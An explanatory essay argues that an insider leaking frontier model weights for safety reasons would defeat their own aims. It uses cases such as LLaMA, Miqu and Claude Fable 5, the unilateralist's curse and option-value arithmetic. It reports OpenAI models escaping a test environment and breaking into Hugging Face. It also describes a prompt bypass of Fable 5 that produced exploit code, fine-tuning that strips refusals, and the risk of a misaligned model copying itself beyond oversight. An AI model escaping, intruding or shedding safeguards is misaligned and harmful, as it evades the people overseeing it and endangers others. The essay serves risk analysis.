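# Why leaking frontier model weights defeats the aims of a safety-motivated insider

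## What a leak of model weights is, and what a safety-minded employee might want from it

A leak of model weights is the unauthorised public release of the file that holds a trained AI model. Most companies at the front of the field keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. A safety-motivated insider is someone with authorised access at an AI developer who acts to reduce the dangers of AI. An insider who came to fear the model might consider publishing the file to warn the world, force new legislation or end one company's control. Whether a leak would achieve these aims is a separate question from whether it would be legal or loyal. The main reason to doubt that it would achieve them is that the file contains the capability the insider fears.

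Such fears can be well founded. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, running without their usual guardrails, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out, ordinary users had no access to the versions involved. Employees could therefore watch a danger develop that outsiders could not see.

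### Weights

A large AI model is a very long calculation. It turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of other numbers called weights, and turns the result into an answer. The weights get their values during training, when a program runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

A model's weights contain the result of nearly everything its developer spent on building it. For this reason, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, singled out weights for protection. Its study covered frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Anyone rebuilding either model from scratch would need the chips, the data and the developer's improved methods.

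According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than eleven trillion words of output. These 2024 estimates rely on outside reporting, but even if they were far off, running a model would still cost much less than training one.

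RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes, which gives a security team some chance of noticing when they are moved. But any copy works as well as the original. The weights don't include the training code, the data or the staff's know-how, so a recipient can run and alter the finished model but doesn't get the means to train its successor.

### Hosted and open-weight models

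Developers choose how much access to give to a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options. A company can keep a model entirely to itself, let people use it through an app, let outside software send requests to it, or let customers adapt a version on the company's servers. A model that users can reach only through its developer's servers is called a hosted model. The developer keeps the weights and can watch what people do, change the model or cut someone off.

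An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call these models open source, but most come without the training code and data that the term implies.

The practical difference lies in the safeguards, which include both the refusals a developer trains into a model and the filters, monitoring and account bans it runs around it. When Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He told CBS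 News that some companies control how you deal with the helper, while others give you one to "take home and do whatever you want with".

Publishing weights has benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention that it lets researchers examine a model closely, small organisations use models they could never afford to train, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

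A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, however, can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after hostile retraining, release it in stages, or decide against release. A leak turns a hosted model into an open-weight one with none of these precautions. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that stolen weights would carry the risks of open-weight models "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

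### Leak, theft and disclosure of evidence

People use "leak" for several acts with very different consequences. In a leak of weights, the insider puts the file where anyone can take it. Rival developers, governments, criminals, academics and hobbyists all get the same file, and the insider cannot control who gets it first.

Security specialists worry mostly about theft on behalf of a single party. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get the weights to a foreign government. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, asked five AI companies for data on attempts to reach their weights.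 He wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click (Alexandra Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Such a theft would be grave, but it would add only one holder, who would have good reason to keep the weights from everyone else.

Disclosing evidence means sharing documents, test results or testimony about a model, but not the model itself. Bengio and colleagues note that, because so much AI development happens out of public view, some governance frameworks already protect employees who do this.

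Two older cases show how much disclosing information differs from leaking weights. Both appear in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), a philosophical paper on people who act alone for the common good. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was but gave no one a military capability. In the late 1970s, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and printed it. They wanted public scrutiny of nuclear policy, which they believed secrecy left to a security elite, and they accepted that the article might help other countries build the bomb. The article therefore supplied part of a capability. Leaking weights goes further because it gives the recipient the finished product, whereas the article's readers still had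 to build a bomb.

Distillation belongs to none of these categories, though news reports often mention it alongside theft. It means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the capability without accessing the weights file. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

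### Four aims, and where they pull apart

A safety-motivated insider could want any of four things from a leak. The first is more time before dangerous systems exist, so that laws and research on controlling them can catch up. The second is to keep models away from people who would use them for attacks. The third is public oversight, which requires that legislators, regulators and voters know what developers know and can act on it. The fourth is to prevent any single company or state from holding unchecked power through AI.

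People who care about AI safety tend to favour all four, so it is easy to miss that they conflict. Limiting who holds a powerful model keeps it from criminals but also makes the few holders very powerful, which is why some people see openness as a check on power. Oversight can conflict with keeping dangerous knowledge scarce, since a test report detailed enough to convince an expert may also help someone with bad intentions.

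The public debate of July 2026 split along similar lines. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, discussed a letter in favour of open weights alongside another that called for control over the pace of AI development. The two demands are compatible in principle, but someone who holds a frontier model's weights and is considering publishing them may find it hard to honour both.

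The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction of unprecedented force, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British bomb project. He wanted to prevent a German monopoly, but his disclosure left less time before a bomb was built. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

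An insider who expects a leak to serve one aim at the expense of another has to decide how much each one matters, and reasonable people will disagree about that. If a leak served none of the four aims, the insider would not have to weigh them against each other.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose an insider concludes after careful thought that a leak would do good on balance. The number of colleagues in the same position then matters a great deal, because of what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take a step alone, and each acts on a private judgement of whether it serves the common good, the group takes the step more often than it should, because one member who overrates it is enough to make it happen.

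Say that leaking a certain model would in fact do harm, that 20 employees are able to leak it, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the leak good. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%. The chance that at least one goes wrong is what remains:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

If 20 employees are each right 95% of the time, and their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. With five employees it is 23%, and with 100 it is above 99%.

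Nobody in this model is selfish or rash. In the paper's fuller version, each person's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 50% chance that someone in a group of four will mistakenly act. The average of many such estimates would be close to the true value, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows.

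The 64% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Colleagues read the same test results and talk to one another, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same judgment, the chance would fall back to 5%. Fear of prosecution will stop some people who think a leak is right. Developers can also reduce the number of people able to leak the weights, because most uses of a model, according to RAND, do not require free access to read them in full.

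Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool what they know, defer to existing law or to a vote, or ask themselves how a vote would go. Failing that, they can act only if the estimated benefit exceeds zero by some margin. In one version of the model, with four people, that margin is one standard deviation of the error in each person's estimate.

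One objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied colleagues and institutions. Ellsberg, for example, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online response, builds on the concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, that the vote could include outsiders, and that people in the past may have deferred too much for other reasons.

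The historical reply supports disclosing evidence more than it supports leaking weights. Leaked documents also stay public, but they spread claims that other people can check and rebut, while leaked weights spread a working capability. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the act.

### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because a state that had obtained a rival's weights would keep quiet about it, and the same assessment warns that current security may not hold against sophisticated attackers. Their statement also covers theft but not leaks, and RAND had already counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly (Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu). In autumn 2026, Alper still described known thefts of weights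 as few, compared with numerous reported cases of distillation.

As of early October 2026, there is no publicly known case of an insider leaking a frontier model's weights for the sake of safety. A public leak is hard to hide, so this absence is stronger evidence than the absence of confirmed thefts, although a leaker's motive can stay hidden. Without a known case, nobody can measure the effects of such a leak, so the argument has to rest on what anyone who holds the weights can do with them, and on analogies with weights that became public in other ways and dangerous tools that leaked in other fields.

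## Why a public release of weights cannot be undone

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours. They had forgotten to run the required toxicity testing, and apologised in a statement that Android Authority reproduced. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub and to Hugging Face.

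Microsoft was well placed to recall its model because it controlled the original files, noticed the mistake almost at once and owns GitHub. It declined to comment, so how hard it tried is unclear. People who reposted the model also faced less legal risk than people who repost a leaked one, because Microsoft had published it itself. But an insider who leaked a model and then regretted it would be in a weaker position than Microsoft. They would have no control over any copy, and only the developer would have the right to demand that websites remove one.

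### What a takedown can reach

A takedown notice is a copyright owner's demand that a website remove material. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) sets the procedure. It works well against a single file on a well-run site, but it has gaps even there. GitHub explains in *A Better DMCA Process* that it leaves up forks, which are other users' copies of a project, unless the notice explicitly includes them. If a user contests a notice, the material goes back up after 10 to 14 days unless the owner starts legal action, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Copyright may not cover weights at all, because a training program sets the numbers and no person writes them.

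Other copies are not hosted on a website. In a torrent, people who have downloaded a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so the owner can ask sites to remove the link but has no central server to shut down. The owner cannot force the deletion of a copy on someone's own disk without identifying that person and going to court.

As the file spreads, people also compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. The smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model has 6.74 billion weights, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and about four gigabytes at four bits each, with some loss of quality. Each compressed version is a new file that the owner has to find and report separately.

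Other people train the model further and can publish either the whole altered model or only an adapter, a small file of changes that a user applies to a copy of the original. A leaked internal Google memo, republished in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noted that adapters can be thousands of times smaller than a full set of changes. Their makers could also share them separately from the weights and so, according to the memo, without being bound by Meta's licence. Because an adapter contains none of the leaked weights, it is a poor target for a copyright claim.

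People also merge models by combining the weights of two or more into a new one. The owner then has to recognise its own weights inside a file with a different name and size.

| What exists after a release | What a takedown can do |
|---|---|
| Upload on a hosting site | Remove it, if the owner finds it and nobody successfully contests the notice |
| Torrent | Remove links from some sites, while downloaders go on sharing |
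| Copy on a private disk | Nothing |
| Compressed or retrained version | Remove public uploads one at a time |
| Adapter | Probably little, since the file holds none of the original weights |
| Merged model | Remove public uploads, if the owner can show what went into them |

Takedowns still keep a model off the most convenient sites and discourage people who have a reputation to protect, but those are seldom the people an insider worries about. After the LLaMA leak, Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta's model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it.

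File size may be a better obstacle. The largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, whereas RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. Fewer hobbyists could store or share a file that large, so it would probably spread more slowly, and action in the first hours might catch more of the copies. But the holders it missed would tend to be organisations with ample storage and a strong interest in keeping the file.

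### LLaMA, from leak to open release

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The same day, someone proposed adding the torrent link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page. Several torrents were soon circulating, and CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. An engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official version told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

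Meta sent its first takedown requests on 6 March, against copies on Hugging Face. The site complied, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights, as Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

Four days later Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running compressed versions of LLaMA on a laptop. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Willison (2023) described running the smallest model on his own machine that night and the next size up in the morning. Meta rated the larger of the two above GPT-3, which had needed several specialised chips costing thousands of dollars each. Willison had expected to wait a few more years before he could run such a model himself. By 12 March another user had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a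 hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, at about ten seconds per token, and a day later someone else had it running on a phone.

On 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had trained to follow instructions. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, they withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. The article noted the irony that conscientious researchers would obey Meta's terms and bad actors would not. Withholding the weights made little difference to the spread of the technique. The Google memo reports that a programmer named Eric Wang published code that could do the same kind of training within hours on a single consumer graphics card.

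Meta's next notice, sent to GitHub on 20 March 2023, targeted llama-dl, a script that downloaded the weights from a mirror. The notice alleged that most of the project's forks also infringed, so GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedown succeeded in removing these copies of the script, but it came eighteen days after the leak, and anyone who had already run the script kept the weights.

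At the end of March, a group from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA that cost about $300 to train. In early April, researchers at Berkeley released Koala, also built on LLaMA, which cost about $100 to train. In their test, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. The memo's author concluded from results like these that Google was losing its advantage. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, and the comparisons behind it were rough, but no one disputes how quickly the derivatives appeared.

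In June two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak. On 18 July, less than five months after the weights leaked, the company published Llama 2, a better model than the one it had tried to recall. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Nobody outside Meta knows how much the leak influenced the decision to release it. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, had told The Verge that the leak would make companies less willing to share models with researchers. But according to the Google memo, Meta had gained most from the leak because outsiders were now improving its architecture without pay.

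The original LLaMA has remained in circulation. Huggyllama's *llama-7b* page on Hugging Face hosts the smallest of the first LLaMA models. In early 2025 it showed 193,615 downloads in a month and listed 590 adapters made for the model. In June 2026 it showed 189,033 downloads. Automated tests may account for many of these, and the files are intended only for people with Meta's approval, so the page doesn't prove that Meta tried to remove this copy and failed. But it does show how long a model can stay in use after its developer has replaced it several times. Others have made further copies from huggyllama's files, such as QuantFactory's *llama-7b-GGUF*, a set of compressed versions.

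The leaker's motive is unknown. Meta would not discuss the origin of the files with The Verge and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could describe an approved researcher who broke the terms or someone who obtained approval under false pretences.

### Miqu, NovelAI and the use of a watermark

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, users found that it equalled or beat the best open-weight model from Mistral, a French AI company, in most of their tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version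 of an old Mistral model. Mistral had built the original by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published six months before the leak.

A watermark here is a hidden pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour. If a developer gives each customer a slightly different pattern, it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. Mensch did not explain how Mistral had identified the source, so it is unclear whether the watermark played a part. The risk of being identified could well deter a leak. Once the file is public, though, a watermark only helps the developer find the person responsible and doesn't remove or disable the copies.

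Mistral didn't try to get Miqu back, so the case cannot show whether a takedown would have worked. Mensch left a note on the *miqu-1-70b* Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster, miqudev, "might consider attribution". About a year later, the page was still online with the note in its history.

Within days of the leak, another user had converted the compressed files back into the full-length format needed for further training. The conversion couldn't restore the precision lost in compression, but it made the model easier to alter. Someone then merged this version with a second model to make a larger one, and compressed the result again. The page for that descendant, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, lists its full ancestry, with a warning in capitals that the model is "based on a leaked asset" and has no licence. It was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak, but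 had only five downloads in the previous month. Descendants may fall out of use because better models replace them, but that does not mean they have been recalled.

The weights of NovelAI's image generator became public in October 2022, after an intruder whose motive is unknown broke into the company's systems. NovelAI sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. Hobbyists built other anime generators from the leaked weights, then merged those with one another. Few of these models have their ancestry documented as fully as miquliz does. After several rounds of merging, it is hard to say which ones still contain part of the original, or when the last of them went out of use.

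None of these leaks is known to have had anything to do with safety. An unknown person leaked LLaMA, an outsider took NovelAI's model, and a customer's eager employee leaked Miqu, according to Mensch. The leaks caused no catastrophe, but that is little comfort about a leak today because the models were weak by the standards of 2026. LLaMA could not hold a conversation until someone had trained it further. The leaks are better evidence about how files spread, which depends on people's interest in a file and their means of copying it.

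### How Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of partners who defend computer systems the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

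The order was an export control that followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its product, and the government has not explained its reasoning in comparable detail. For the question of reversibility, the fact that the withdrawal worked matters more than who was right.

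The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. By late that evening, Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Even customers who used the models through another company's servers had no copy to fall back on.

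While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision.

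After a hosted model is withdrawn, users keep the answers they have already received, including any exploit code, and a rival could have trained its own model on them. But nobody could ask Fable 5 new questions after it was withdrawn. If its weights had been on public torrents since launch day, the order would have closed the official service and left every other copy running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that released weights cannot be withdrawn.

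### What waiting is worth

An insider who accepts all this may still think that a leak would do more good than harm. Irreversibility is then a reason to wait, because the insider can always leak later but cannot undo a leak. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and simple arithmetic shows how large it can be.

Suppose the insider believes there is a 60% chance that a leak would turn out well, with a gain of 10, and a 40% chance that it would turn out badly, with a loss of 10. The units are arbitrary. The expected value of leaking now is

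0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Suppose the insider could learn by waiting whether the leak would do good or harm. If it would do good, the insider leaks the weights and gains 10. If it would do harm, the insider does nothing and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × 10 = 6. Delay reduces the benefit, so the 6 has to be multiplied by a discount factor *d*, the share of the benefit that survives the delay. Waiting is better when 6*d* is greater than 2, the expected value of leaking immediately. This holds whenever *d* exceeds 1/3, so the insider could lose almost two thirds of the benefit through delay and still do better by waiting.

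The result depends heavily on how sure the insider is at the start. With the same gain and loss, the threshold moves as follows:

| Chance that the leak is good | Value of leaking now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5*d* | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 6*d* | 0.33 |
| 75% | 5 | 7.5*d* | 0.67 |
| 90% | 8 | 9*d* | 0.89 |

An insider who is 90% sure has much less reason to wait. But because of the unilateralist's curse, the most confident person in a group is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits, so the insider should be somewhat suspicious of that 90%. The size of the possible loss matters just as much as confidence. If a bad leak would do 20 units of harm instead of 10, leaking now at 60% confidence would have an expected value of −2, and the insider should not do it even if waiting were impossible.

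The same calculation shows how much of this depends on irreversibility. If the insider could withdraw the weights, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, and a bad release did only 1 unit of harm before it ended, acting at once would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, and waiting would be better only if *d* exceeded 0.93. Trying something is often the quickest way to learn about it when mistakes are easy to correct, but a leak can't serve as a trial because the weights can't be withdrawn.

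In real life nobody learns the answer for certain. Say that the evidence which arrives during the wait, such as new test results or a colleague's objections, points the right way 80% of the time, and that the insider leaks only if it is favourable. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4

before discounting, and *d* has to exceed 1/2. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the value falls to 2, exactly what leaking now is worth. Evidence that weak never gives the insider a good enough reason to change course, so there is no point in waiting for it. The argument for delay fails whenever nothing useful will be learned in time.

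There is often something to learn, sometimes quickly. During the 18-day suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic and its partners reproduced the reported bypass, compared it with what other models could do, and tested a remedy. Deeper questions, such as whether a model would pursue its own goals if it had the chance, may take much longer to answer or remain unanswered.

Waiting is also the worse choice if the insider is too likely to lose the chance to act. The developer might dismiss the insider or restrict access to the weights, or the harm that the leak was meant to prevent might happen first. An insider who has a 75% chance of losing access before the answer comes has a *d* of at most 0.25, so waiting is worth at most 1.5, less than the 2 from leaking now. An insider who believes that a company is about to gain power that nobody could later take away could fairly object that inaction is irreversible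 too. Where that objection holds, waiting is no longer worth more than leaking now.

An insider about to lose their job may too readily assume that this is the last chance for anyone to release the weights, since a colleague with the same access could still do so later. The insider could also pass on test results before losing access, which would let other people start checking the insider's fears while the weights stay where they are.

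## What recipients get: the capability without the safeguards

A leaked copy of a hosted model can do what the original can, but most of the safeguards stay on the developer's servers. The main exception is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which is part of the weights. Recipients can undo it with further training, and some internal versions never had it.

Developers now rely on safeguards when they decide whether to release a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models would help, but a leak would still release them without the protection the companies thought they needed.

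### What stays on the server

When someone sends a request to a hosted model, the developer's software usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model. A filter checks the request and may block it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, and a second filter checks its answer. The developer can also search its records for signs of misuse and close the accounts of people who break its rules. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can change the model or the filters for every user at once.

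| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens to it in a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps left on purpose in the training data | In the weights, as knowledge the model lacks | Survives until someone supplies the knowledge |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Survive until someone retrains the model |
| System prompt | On the developer's servers | Lost, unless the recipient writes a new one |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the developer's servers | Lost |
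| Monitoring | In the developer's records of use | Lost |
| Account bans | In the developer's customer system | Lost, since a downloaded model needs no account |
| Later corrections | In new versions of the model or filters | Never reach the leaked copies |

Some developers publish filters with their open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these filters are useful to people who want them, but anyone else can trivially switch them off. A leak of the weights alone wouldn't include the filters. A conscientious recipient could build replacements, but nobody could make the other recipients do the same.

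Losing later corrections matters because developers often learn what is wrong with a model only after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it couldn't replace the copies people already had.

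The protection built into the weights depends on which version leaks. To find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, researchers often evaluate what Transformer calls "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public product. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with reduced refusals for this reason. An insider who fears an unreleased model may have seen its most alarming results in such a version. If that version leaked, recipients would have few or no refusals to remove.

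### How refusals come off

A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, and developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests afterward. Further training (fine-tuning) can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. According to Casper and colleagues, studies since 2023 have repeatedly found this, even in models that behaved fairly safely as released. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a recipient might weaken them unintentionally.

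The safeguards on hosted models can also be removed or bypassed. Several of these studies altered hosted models through fine-tuning services that run on the developer's servers. Users can also find prompts that get past a hosted model's refusals, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. In both cases the developer can respond by screening the training examples, blocking the prompt or closing the service. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take these steps against people running their own copies.

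Each step of fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights slightly. Casper and colleagues report that the best ordinary methods for teaching refusals, or for making a model forget dangerous material, have consistently failed within dozens of steps of fine-tuning meant to undo them. They estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Altering a frontier model with terabytes of weights would presumably take more hardware and money than altering the models researchers usually test, but it would still cost a tiny fraction of what training one does.

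People routinely remove the safeguards from published models. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term hobbyists use for models altered to stop refusing, and found more than 8,000 results. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because people upload the same one in several sizes and formats. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. He has an interest in the problem because his company sells protection for AI systems, but Casper and colleagues also count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

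Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research on text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

A model that no longer refuses may still give instructions for an attack that are wrong, or no better than what a search engine would find. To measure the danger, someone has to strip the refusals, train the model for the harmful task as an attacker might, and test the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing the weights in 2025, in a worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. For most models, then, outsiders can be confident that the refusals can be removed, but much less confident about how dangerous the result will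 be. A leak would normally happen before anyone outside the company could measure that danger.

### How far tamper resistance has come

Researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning meant to remove them. If they succeeded, a leak would matter less, because the model would stay harmless after recipients got it. The two main approaches are to train a finished model to resist alteration and to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has fewer dangerous capabilities to unlock.

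Results from the first approach have been poor. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. A step can use more than one example, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that developers test their own work too leniently. The methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most tests have also covered only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways.

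Filtering training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data. Their filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. A survey by Casper and colleagues includes this work among the cases where models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien is a lead author of both papers, so the praise isn't independent, but the survey openly discusses the method's limits.

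Keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject offers limited protection because the model can still look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model, though ignorant of biological threats, could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web themselves. It is unknown whether a model that has to look everything up is as useful to an attacker as one that already understands the subject, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so the ignorant model may well be worse at searching.

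Filtering also works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. It seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific domain, but it has not worked well for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxic language and a willingness to help with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, where it ought to have worked, and developers publish too little about their filtering for anyone to say exactly why the results differ.

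Thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle if they cost tens of dollars. Finding good training examples may be harder, because an attacker who wants to put expert knowledge back into a model first has to collect it. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much this slows people down. They expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make removal burdensome.

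Even a good method helps only if the developer used it before the leak. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though only one had a section on it, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may do more than they publish. But these developers intended to release their models, and a company that expects its weights to stay on its own servers has less reason to spend money or give up some model quality to protect them against strangers who have a copy.

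### When the insider fears the model itself

The dangers discussed so far come from people who misuse a model. An insider may instead fear that the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. That insider might see a leak as a way to let outsiders examine the model before the company deploys it.

Researchers at frontier companies already try to prevent a misaligned model from copying itself to a server that the company doesn't control, which Transformer describes as one of their main preoccupations. After such an escape, the developer could no longer monitor the model, correct it by further training or shut it down. A leak has the same result, and if the insider is right that the model is dangerous, it releases a dangerous model that might have failed to escape by itself.

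Even if most people who run the leaked model are curious or careful, the risk grows with the number of holders, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 holders has an independent 1% chance of letting the model act without effective supervision, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Careful holders can't reduce the risk from other people's copies.

### What OpenAI could still halt in July 2026

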